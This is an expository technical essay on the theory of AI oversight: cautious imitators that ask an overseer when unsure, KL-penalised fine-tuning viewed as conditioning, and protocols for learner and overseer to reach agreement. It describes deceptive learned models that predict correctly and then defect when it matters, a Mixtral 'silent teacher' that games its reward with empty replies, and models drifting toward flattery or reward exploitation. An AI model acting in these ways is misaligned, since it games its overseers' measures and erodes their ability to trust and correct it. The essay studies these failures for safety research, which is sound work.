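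The learner's decisions also approach the overseer's. Let δ_t be the total gap, over all actions, between the probability that the learner takes an action unaided and the probability that the overseer would take it. While the true model is among those kept, every lowest probability is at or below the true one, so δ_t is at most θ_t. The next theorem follows almost at once:

E[δ_1³ + δ_2³ + ... given that the true model is always kept] ≤ s / (1 − α/w)

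The last result concerns events that the overseer would be unlikely to cause. Let p be the probability of some event within t steps if the overseer makes every decision. Let r be the probability that it happens with the learner in charge while the true model stays in the kept set. The proof shows that

r × exp(−(s t²/r)^(1/3)) ≤ p

As p goes to zero, r must go to zero too. This holds only if neither the overseer nor the environment reacts to who made earlier decisions. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. An overseer who grows careless because the learner handles all the routine cases would violate it.

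The guarantee is strongest for things the overseer would never do. Take again the overseer who never approves deleting backups. The learner still gives "never approves" a prior weight of 0.1, but now divides the rest equally among approval rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The earlier system, which drew its verdicts at random from the learner's forecast, would have a 90% chance of deleting the backups at some point. The conservative learner with α = 0.001 never deletes them, because the true model is always in the kept set and so the lowest probability of approval is always zero. The learner asks with a probability equal to the highest approval rate in the kept set. It asks roughly 450 questions over about 29,000 requests, then refuses every later request without asking.

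### Setting the threshold

All this depends on the true model always staying in the kept set, which has probability at least 1 − α/w. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues track the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w. It does not change when the learner decides alone, and on average it does not rise when the overseer decides. A positive quantity that behaves this way has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough to keep the model in the set.

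If α is larger than w, this bound guarantees nothing, and the learner may discard the true model before its first decision. Suppose the false model "refuses unless the disk is full" has a weight of 0.995, the true model "always refuses" has 0.005, and α is 0.01. The true model fails the test, so the learner keeps only the false one. With one model left, there is no disagreement to make the learner ask, so the weights never change and it approves every deletion once the disk is full.

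With α = 0.001, the learner keeps both models. The first time the disk is full, one model gives approval a probability of one and the other gives it zero, so the learner is certain to ask. The overseer refuses, and that one answer eliminates the false model.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w, which the developer doesn't know. If α is a hundredth of w, the chance of losing the true model is at most 1%, but s grows like 1/w⁴. For a true model with a prior weight of 2^−100, 1/w⁴ is more than 10^120. By contrast, the bound on total error for a learner that sees every verdict was 69 nats.

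### A travel agency with three fussy clients

The toy experiment in the 2022 paper gives a better idea of how often such a learner asks. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client's tastes, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent.

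The clients want variety in the right proportions. A client quits permanently if the recommendations so far fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after the first recommended restaurant that lacks one.

With α = 10^−14, the learner asked the agent 487 times on average over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with a spread of about 53, and no client ever quit. About 12,300 steps per run involved a request for a recommendation, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models' probabilities for one recommendation to the second client ranged from 11% to 44%, and the learner used 11%.

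This is far better than the theorems guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50, and the bound on the number of questions falls below one per step only after about that many steps. For 32,768 steps, the bound on unlikely events is uninformative unless the overseer's probability is below about e^(−6 × 10^19). Cohen and colleagues believe that much tighter bounds may be possible. The experiment was also easy in some respects, because the list contained the true agent by design and the only lasting effect of a decision could be losing a client.

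### Earlier guarantees and environments that restart

According to Cohen and colleagues, all earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts. That assumption is reasonable for a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, but not for a system that has only one car.

Restarts make it possible to train on many separate runs, but errors can still build up within each run. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs in a fraction ε of the situations that the overseer gets into, its expected number of errors over a run of T steps can reach T²ε, because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar situations where it keeps making more. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is 100 errors. Their improved training method reduces this to about Tε, or 0.1 errors, if the imitator can approximately recover from its mistakes.

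A developer could also train the imitator in a simulation that restarts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this works when the simulation has to include people. Their example is a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can simulate everything a client might need or restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

### How many questions are unavoidable

In 2021, the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced the work and drew a long discussion. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learned model might itself be a planning system with its own goals. Such a model could predict the overseer correctly for a long time so that the learner gives it more weight, and then give a false prediction when it matters most. The conservative learner guards against this by asking the overseer whenever the models it has kept disagree.

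One commenter described a case in which this protection requires a very large number of questions. In a simple version, the learner has a million equally plausible models. One is true, and each of the others matches it except on one decision, which is different for each model. On each of these decisions, the learner cannot tell whether the one model that differs from the rest is true or false, so it has to ask the overseer. Each answer eliminates only one model, so the learner needs about a million questions. In general, the number of questions grows like 1/w.

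Cohen replied that real models would rarely be so evenly matched. At first, a typical observation should eliminate a large share of the false models, so the number of questions grows only like the logarithm of 1/w. He suggested having the overseer make all the early decisions, then using the resulting weights as the new prior. The commenter answered that this rapid elimination must end if any deceptive models exist, because a competent one would avoid early mistakes.

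Another commenter sketched a learner that asks less often. Suppose the dangerous models have total prior weight at most ε, the true model has weight at least δ, and every model definitely predicts either "approve" or "reject". The learner discards models with weight below δ and compares the total weights behind the two answers. It asks the overseer only if the two totals differ by at most ε and both answers still have some support, so the dangerous models alone can never determine what it does.

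At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each question still eliminates at least one model, so the total number of questions is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 2^−90 and δ is 2^−100, the total is about 1,100 instead of 2^100. But nobody knows the ratio ε/δ, and the first commenter thought it could well be 2^100 or more. The sketch also assumes that the system is safe whenever it follows only harmless models, and that pausing to ask never causes harm, though a surgical robot might not be able to wait for an answer.

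### Objections to the conservative imitator

The theorems require the list to include an accurate model of the overseer, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. With the tired overseer and a list of fixed approval rates, the kept models all settle near the same wrong rate. They then hardly disagree, so the learner almost stops asking. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the kept models share. Cohen and colleagues hope that the learner will still avoid disasters if its best approximation of the overseer does, but have not proved it.

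The computation required is another obstacle, because the learner has to maintain weights for a huge number of models and compare the leading ones at every step. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew a practical way to approximate this. One obvious candidate is to train several neural networks and ask the overseer when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite an earlier experiment in which an imitator that did this was more robust, though in an environment that restarts. But networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

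Finally, the learner copies the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer approves inaccurate summaries because they haven't read the pages where the errors occur, a perfect imitator will approve them too, and it won't ask because it isn't unsure of the overseer's answer. The theorems limit how much more dangerous the system can be than the overseer, but they can't make it safer, and an imitator won't become much more capable than the overseer either.

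### Asking without a Bayesian prior

A later paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), keeps the cautious use of several models but applies it to blocking actions. It assumes that one of the models is right, but that we don't know which. If all the models are equally credible, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is a safe upper limit. If they are not, the method finds the model with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm, and uses that model's prediction.

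Suppose three models have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 90%. The weighted average is 5.7%, but the method picks the third model and reports 90%. When observations are independent and follow a fixed distribution, the reported probability is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. This also requires the true model to have a positive prior weight, and nobody can tell from the theorem when the guarantee has begun to hold.

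In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without the prior. They assume instead that what the overseer does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The learner can then ask the overseer when a situation is too far from those it has already asked about.

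They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, a much stricter standard than a low average error. A system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 steps without one. They first prove that, without further assumptions, any learner whose rate of asking goes to zero can face situations in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the overseer would certainly avoid one.

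The positive result requires the overseer's way of deciding to belong to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. For such classes, both the rate of asking and the total added risk of catastrophe go to zero as the run gets longer. The class may contain uncountably many ways of deciding, but it must include the overseer's, so this approach does not avoid misspecification either.

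*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also obtain reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no restarts. The system's average reward approaches what the overseer would have obtained from the same starting point, and its rate of asking goes to zero. The overseer need not be perfect, but the system is only guaranteed to do about as well as the overseer. A 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy allows a system to do better than its overseer if the overseer never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. However, Kosoy's result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses.

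Relying on similarity can lose much more reward when situations differ in many ways. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the total reward lost over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 when n is 1. When n is 10, it is about 530,000, or more than half a unit of reward per step.

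## Choosing outputs by the learned predictions

An imitator that asks when unsure mostly does what the overseer would have done. Developers usually want more than imitation, so they use learned predictions to choose outputs, for example by training a model to write what the overseer is likely to approve. Predictions that were right about ordinary outputs can be wrong about the chosen ones. In a 2022 proposal, Johnston tries to identify when the predictions stay right.

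### Foreseeing what a text model will write

In Johnston's argument, P is a language model's distribution over streams of texts, and Q is the overseer's. In a comment under *When can a mimic surprise you?*, he lists four assumptions:

- The model learns approximately as a Bayesian would.
- It writes by drawing samples from its predictions.
- Its prior overlaps enough with the overseer's. In the ideal case, the two regard exactly the same events as possible.
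- The model and the overseer learn from the same data.

If the overseer is Bayesian too, the merging theorem applies, and the overseer's and the model's forecasts of the next human-written text converge. Because the model writes by sampling from its forecast, an overseer who can predict what people write can also predict what the model will write.

This would make it safer to aim at something easy to measure. Suppose an overseer knows from long experience how often a book rated 4.8 stars is actually good. If the model's books follow the same pattern, the overseer can ask for 4.8-star books and get good ones about as often as expected. In 2023, Johnston added the assumption that a text has the same consequences whoever wrote it. A system that ran experiments to write its text might violate this assumption.

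The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the priors are compatible. Johnston compares an untrained network with an infant's brain and suggests that the two need only agree on which texts are possible, not on which are likely. He doubts that every vaguely brain-like network would meet this condition. Language models in 2023 were much better than people at predicting the next word but worse than skilled writers at producing long, correct texts, so their forecasts had not merged exactly with anyone's. If the model's prior is broader than the overseer's, the overseer may also be wrongly certain that their predictions will agree, like the overseer who ruled out approval rates above one half.

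Johnston also mentions experiments in which models trained first on nonsense text did well on later tasks. He thinks this slightly weakens the idea that models are useful because they learned from the same kind of text as people.

One commenter objected that a distribution over books "in every detail" would put all its weight on the books already read. A learner must discard some information, and deciding what to discard amounts to choosing a coarse model of the world. Johnston replied that the merging theorem does not depend on counting how often each book occurs, but he agreed that the objection illustrates why convergence might fail in practice.

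### Agreement on a few features

Johnston's fallback is to require agreement only about a few features of a text, such as whether it looks right to the overseer and whether it is true, rather than about its exact words. These two features have only four combinations, so the overseer can easily start with a prior that rules out no set of proportions for them, whereas nobody knows how to compare a person's prior over all possible texts with a network's.

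Suppose the overseer misjudges 1% of true texts and 1% of false ones, and half of all ordinary texts are true. Then 99% of the ordinary texts that look right to the overseer are true. Now suppose only 10% of the model's texts are true. Of 1,000 texts from the model, 99 look right and are true, and 9 look right but are false, so only about 92% of those that look right are true. So besides judging texts well, the overseer has to forecast correctly how often the model produces each combination of looking right or wrong and being true or false.

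The overseer sees only the features, while the model has learned from the full texts. Johnston argues that this difference does no harm if the order of the texts carries no information, because then only the long-run proportions matter, and both the overseer and the model can learn them. Without that assumption, the overseer's forecast converges only to what the model would predict from the features alone.

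The model's task is harder because it has to write texts with the right features, not just estimate how common those features are. A model that cannot reliably write true text will not match the overseer's forecast. GPT-3, for example, invented references that Johnston's father once spent a day looking for.

Convergence may be slow, and Johnston worried that it may be faster for some features than for others. With simple sampling, estimating a feature's frequency to within about a tenth of its value takes the overseer about 100 texts if half of them have the feature, but about a million if one in 10,000 does. A model could therefore be very predictable at its task while its rare dangerous outputs remained unpredictable. Johnston thought agreement in every detail would almost never occur. He gave rough agreement a 45% chance and expected that estimate to fluctuate.

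He proposed a test in which volunteers label human-written and model-written texts, and researchers train one classifier on each set. The researchers then try both classifiers on new model-written texts. If the theory is right, the gap between the classifiers' performance should shrink as models improve.

### Selection as conditioning

The simplest way to select outputs is to generate many and discard those that fail a test. The remaining outputs follow the model's distribution conditioned on passing the test. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that fine-tuning can produce the same distribution without discarding samples.

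Let r(x) be the reward for text x, and let π be the distribution of the fine-tuned model. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from P:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β D(π, P)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target distribution

P*(x) = P(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into J gives

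J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π, P*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = P*, so P* is the unique best distribution. If the reward is 0 for success and minus infinity for failure, the factor e^(r(x)/β) is 1 for successful texts and 0 for the others, so P* is P conditioned on success.

Suppose 60% of a model's texts are true and approved, 5% are false and approved, and the overseer rejects the other 35%. After conditioning on approval, about 92% of the texts are true. With a milder reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, some rejected texts remain, but the ratio of true to false among approved texts is still 12 to 1, because the reward multiplies the probability of every approved text by the same factor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that this milder version approaches exact conditioning as the penalty's weight, β,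 goes to zero. With no penalty, every distribution over approved texts earns the same reward, including one that always produces the same text.

If the overseer's forecast matches P exactly, the two still agree after both are conditioned on approval. If they match only approximately, conditioning can magnify the difference. If the total variation distance between them is d, and at least one of them assigns approval a probability of s, the distance after conditioning is at most d/s. This bound can be tight. Suppose the overseer expects 2% of texts to pass a demanding test, all of them true, but in fact 1% are true and pass and 1% are false and pass. The distance is 0.01 before conditioning and 0.5 after. Weak merging makes d shrink as data accumulates, but a developer who keeps making the test harder also shrinks s, so d/s need not shrink.

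### When success depends on the world

The derivation assumes that the text alone determines success. Johnston mainly warns about goals that also depend on the world. In his example, a developer tunes a model to write books that persuade a randomly chosen reader, with a reward of 0 if the reader agrees with the book's thesis and minus infinity otherwise. Ordinary books cover all sorts of subjects and persuade about 1% of readers, but after tuning, every book the model writes argues that the sky is blue.

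This happens because a book with any chance of failing has an average reward of minus infinity, so the tuned model produces only books that are certain to persuade. Suppose one book in 100,000 argues that the sky is blue and persuades everyone, while each of the others persuades 1% of its readers. Books about the blue sky account for only 0.1% of successful persuasion in the original distribution, but for all of the tuned model's output. An overseer who forecast the output by thinking about persuasive books in general would be almost completely wrong.

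Milder rewards do not reliably prevent this. With a reward of 1 for persuasion and 0 for failure, books about the blue sky make up 17% of the output at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.05.

Tuning does give true conditioning if the reward is the logarithm of a text's probability of success and β = 1, which Korbak and colleagues' derivation allows. The tuned model then writes the kinds of books that have persuaded people, and only 0.1% of its books are about the sky. But its books persuade only about 1.1% of readers, because most of the original successes were due to the reader. A developer who wants persuasion will not be satisfied with that rate and will push the model towards the books that never fail.

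Johnston suggests measuring the danger in advance by estimating the probability, given success, that the text was one of those certain to succeed. If this probability is above 1 − ε, the tuned distribution differs from true conditioning by less than 2ε on any event. In the example, this probability is 0.1%.

If an overseer's approval depends partly on mood or fatigue, training on it favours texts that would win approval whatever state the overseer is in. Johnston gives the example of an overseer who mostly enjoyed fantasy among human-written books, but whose favourite model-written books are mostly flattery.

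### A penalty towards an imitator

So far P has been both the starting point and the standard of comparison. But often the developer trusts a person, and P is only a model of that person. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to the person.

If an overseer never approves deleting backups, an imitator that uses Laplace's rule still gives approval a probability of 1/1,002 after 1,000 refusals. Making an event of probability p certain produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, so a system that always approves the next deletion diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats. Its divergence from the overseer is infinite, because the overseer never approves. After a million refusals, its divergence from the imitator is still only 13.8 nats.

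The theorem covers a Bayesian imitator that gives some weight to every computable model of the person. Once an event E happens for the first time, some plan earns as close to the maximum expected reward as we like while diverging from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total over the rest of the system's life. Δ is a constant plus the combined length of the shortest programs that specify the reward, the event, and a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far.

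The proof uses rival models like the one that behaves normally until the disk fills up. These rivals carry out the high-reward plan once E occurs. Describing this extra behaviour takes Δ bits, so the rivals hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the weight until E occurs. A system trained for reward can therefore make their plan certain with a penalty of Δ bits.

If Δ is 200, that comes to 139 nats, which is only 0.00014 nats per action over a million actions. The bound does not depend on the person's character. It depends on the amount of training data only because events with short descriptions become harder to find as more of them happen. This helps very little, since the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

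The result is alarming only if the highest-reward plans are bad, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. A strict enough limit on total divergence would still exclude such plans. Cohen and colleagues also show that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because even with a perfect model of the person, only the actions that maximise the reward would become more likely.

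### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a copy of it to play a teacher in a conversation, while the original model played the student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies were, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

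The teachers learned to give empty replies. These tend to make the student's replies empty too, and an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance early to establish this pattern, and continuing it took almost none of it. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

With an allowance of 10 nats, the trained model can always do something that the original model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained model is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them.

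GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%. Making conversations longer under the same total divergence limit did not weaken the effect. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, so Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking total divergence instead of divergence per token.

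The experiment shows that an imitator can leave simple, unlikely behaviour easy for a reward-seeking system to reach. It does not show that the best plans for reward are generally simple, which the theorem also needs, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. The comparison with real teachers also rests on a guess about the training data.

### Replacing the imitator

Their remedy is to measure divergence from the conservative imitator, which never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, as long as the imitator keeps the true model. Divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as divergence from the person, so a system that keeps the first within the allowance also keeps the second within it. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, so the system cannot do it.

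The protection is much weaker for things the person would do very rarely. With an allowance of 10 nats, the system could still have about a 52% chance of doing something the person would do with a probability of one in a billion. The conservative imitator may also give every action a probability too low to fit the allowance, and then the system has to stop and ask for help.

In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour too. The first answered that rewards extend further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This seems right, but an imperfect reward can also do the most harm in those steps.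 Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may limit superhuman performance.

A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggested checking whether an output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. The silent teacher would probably fail this check, since a summary of its lesson would be very odd.

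### Tests of penalised fine-tuning

The conditioning result describes the best possible distribution, which training may not reach. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the result in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate every probability. A small network answered 64 multiplication problems, and a checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems, and conditioning would leave this share unchanged.

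Training without a penalty lowered the share to 2.5% when each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer. It raised the share to an average of 16% when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. The problems share the network's parameters, so discouraging or rewarding an answer on one problem also discourages or rewards it on others. Giving each problem a separate copy of the network removed this dependence.

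In the case with separate wrong answers, a penalty of β = 0.3 restored the original share, as the theory predicts. The penalty kept the output predictable, but it also preserved the original model's mistakes, so the network's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Training can also resemble conditioning when there is no penalty. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of these programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang therefore suggests that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones, though the result could differ for larger models or longer training.

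Weak penalties cause another problem when the model cannot represent the conditioned distribution exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model is valid 93% of the time and is at a distance of 0.07 from exact conditioning. Another is valid 98% of the time, but it produces one output 88% of the time and is at a distance of 0.54. Once β is below about 0.064, the second scores better in training, which would surprise an overseer who expected varied outputs. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train directly towards the conditioned distribution, using measures of distance that penalise missing outputs more heavily. On a theorem-proving benchmark, their method covered more problems than any earlier one.

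Results on whether penalties prevent models from exploiting a flawed reward are mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an early finding that an explicit penalty raises the measured reward at the same divergence but not the true reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference, and exploitation measured with a stronger judge was similar at every weight.

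*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the opposite for its own training method. Even a penalty weight of 0.01 kept strict exploitation at or below 0.7%, compared with 42% to 55% without the penalty. The exception was a prompt labelled "Pro-hack", where exploitation was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so they do not show that a particular weight is safe in general.

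*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out a trade-off that exists whatever the penalty's weight. Near the best distribution for a given penalty, making bad outputs rarer must lower the average return, including the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead tries to keep the reward accurate by steering training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a divergence penalty on several kinds of task, including mathematics problems graded by a language model.

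## Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

The learner and the overseer may each know something the other does not. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel et al., 2024) gives the example of a doctor and a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, while the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two can repeatedly exchange and revise their predictions until they agree. In such exchanges, both parties predict an outcome in the world, such as whether a treatment works or a piece of code contains a bug, rather than the overseer's verdict.

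### A shared prior and private information

Suppose two Bayesians start with the same prior and then observe different things. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

Let a be the learner's probability for the event and b the overseer's, and let C be the set of situations consistent with their common knowledge. We can divide C into pieces, one for each thing the learner might have observed. The learner's probability must be a in every piece, because otherwise a would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event given C is an average over these pieces, so it is also a. If we instead divide C by what the overseer might have observed, the same reasoning shows that this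 probability is b. The learner and overseer share the same prior, so a = b.

Aumann's theorem relies on a shared prior, whereas merging relies on shared data. Without a shared prior, a and b are the probabilities that two different priors give to the event. Exact common knowledge is less essential, since *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the theorem to approximate common knowledge and to cases where the parties know only that each estimate lies in some range.

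### Talking until they agree

Aumann's theorem does not explain how the estimates become common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if there are finitely many possible situations, taking turns announcing their current estimates is enough to bring the parties to agreement after a finite number of rounds.

Suppose an output belongs to one of nine equally likely types, and only types 3 and 4 contain an error. The learner can tell whether the type is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The overseer can tell whether it is in the range 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9. The actual type is 1.

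1. The learner puts the chance of an error at 1/3. It would have given the same answer for types 4–6, so the overseer learns only that the type is not 7, 8 or 9.
2. The overseer already knew that the type was between 1 and 4, and answers 1/2. For types 5 and 6 the answer would have been zero, so the learner can now rule those out.
3. The learner repeats 1/3. If the type had been 4, the learner would now be certain of an error, so the overseer can rule out type 4.
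4. The overseer moves to 1/3, and they agree.

The learner's estimate never changed, but hearing it a second time changed the overseer's.

The number of rounds in this result can grow with the number of possible situations, which may be enormous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson removed that dependence in 2005. As Collina and colleagues recount, he proved that two Bayesians with a shared prior agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the prior is. The parties still have to calculate correct probabilities in every round, which may be infeasible. The number of steps in Aaronson's method for approximating them grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

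### Calibration in place of a shared prior

Collina and colleagues obtain the same bound without a prior. Their protocol handles one case a day over many days:

1. The learner and the overseer each see their own information about the case.
2. The learner predicts the outcome y, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The overseer replies with a prediction, the learner replies to that, and so on.
4. They stop when two successive predictions differ by less than ε.
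5. Both then see y.

Let p(t, k) be the prediction made in round k on day t, and y(t) the outcome that day. A party is conversation-calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

Σ 1[p(t, k) = v] × 1[p(t, k−1) = v′] × (p(t, k) − y(t)) = 0

The sum runs over all days on which the conversation reaches round k, and each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, the event must have happened on 80% of the days on which the overseer said 50% in round 2 and the learner answered 80% in round 3. The full definition allows small errors and sorts the other party's predictions into narrow ranges.

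The proof shows that each disagreement makes the predictions more accurate. On the days in the example, the average squared error of the overseer's 50% is 0.25 and that of the learner's 80% is 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous prediction by at least ε lowers the average squared error by at least ε². If the parties still disagree on more than a share δ of days, the average over all days falls by more than ε²δ in that round. It starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so this can happen in at most

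1/(ε²δ)

rounds. On all but a share δ of days, the parties agree by then.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their predictions come within ten percentage points of each other on 95% of days after at most 2,000 rounds. If the opening predictions are calibrated, their average squared error is at most 0.25, and the same argument lowers the limit to about 500 rounds. Either number is far more than a doctor would complete, but both describe a worst case in which every round improves accuracy by the smallest possible amount.

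These figures assume perfect calibration, which takes time to learn. For finitely many days, Collina and colleagues prove a bound twice as large, or 4,000 rounds. Their guarantee requires a number of days that grows like 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is eight billion here even ignoring constants.

The parties can also exchange only the actions they recommend, such as "approve", "reject" or "send for audit". They stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best action, measured by the overseer's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If a calibrated party expects to gain ε by switching to its own recommendation, switching does gain ε on average. Each disagreement therefore adds ε to utility, whereas before it removed only ε² from the squared error. The bound falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 200 in the example, and the formal version adds one more round. The two bounds are not directly comparable,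 though, because ε now measures lost utility instead of a gap between probabilities.

The parties must be calibrated, but they need not share a prior or be ideal reasoners who know how likely each case is. The result holds even if an adversary picks the cases. Bayesians who know the correct distribution automatically meet the calibration condition, however the other party behaves. For two such Bayesians, Collina and colleagues also recover a version of Aaronson's theorem, in which a single conversation ends within 3/(ε²δ) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

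They also show how to make any existing learner conversation-calibrated. The learner opens with its ordinary prediction. After that, it bases each reply on past outcomes, which it records separately for each round and each range of the overseer's latest prediction. For example, if the overseer predicts 70% in round 2, and events given 70% in that round have happened 60% of the time, the learner replies with about 60%.

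This only works if the outcomes become known. Nobody can calibrate predictions about errors on pages that nobody reads. A developer might instead record the overseer's verdicts as the outcomes, but then the predictions would converge on those verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

The overseer must be calibrated too. Suppose an overseer says 90%, whatever the learner replies, about events that happen 60% of the time. A calibrated learner will keep answering 60%, so the two will never agree.

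### Agreement that leaves knowledge unused

Two parties can agree without having combined what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. The learner and the overseer each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the event happens exactly when the two results differ. Each gives it a probability of 50%, so they agree immediately and the exchange ends. If they had shared their results, both would have known whether the event happens.

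Collina and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. If a predictor that uses both parties' information can beat a constant guess, at least one party must be able to do so, if only slightly, using only its own information. The coin example does not meet this condition. Linear predictors do, because a linear predictor that uses both parties' information is the sum of two parts, one for each party. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too.

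Each party must also use its own information well. However we group the days by its own prediction and the other party's last one, its predictions must be at least as accurate in each group as those of any predictor available to it. Under these conditions, the average squared error of the final predictions approaches or falls below that of the best predictor in a class that uses both parties' information. The parties have to converse to get this result. In one of the paper's constructions, the best predictors are all linear, but no way of combining the parties' separate best predictions matches what they could achieve with pooled information.

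Without a condition of this kind, agreement can have almost no value. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the parties immediately agree on the best action and still choose badly. If a conversation of 20 bits would allow perfect decisions, immediate agreement may give a utility of only 2^−10, or about 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. Such agreement can also break down if the parties keep talking. Once the agreed action will never change, their utility is at least 2^−10, but reaching that point can take far more communication than telling each other everything. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore design the conversation for the task, using an algorithm that sorts each party's observations into a small number of groups and finds a short exchange about those groups that is nearly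 as good as the best short conversation.

What the parties exchange matters as well. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study a chain of clues, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. With three clues, b1, b2 and b3, the probability of the event, say that a program has a bug, is

0.5 + 0.20 b1 + 0.15 b1b2 + 0.10 b1b2b3

Suppose the overseer sees b1 and b3, the learner sees b2, and b1 is +1. The overseer first predicts 70%. The learner replies with 85% if b2 is +1 and 55% if it is −1. The overseer can therefore infer from a reply of 55% that b2 is −1. If b3 is +1, the overseer can then work out that the probability is really 45% and clear the program.

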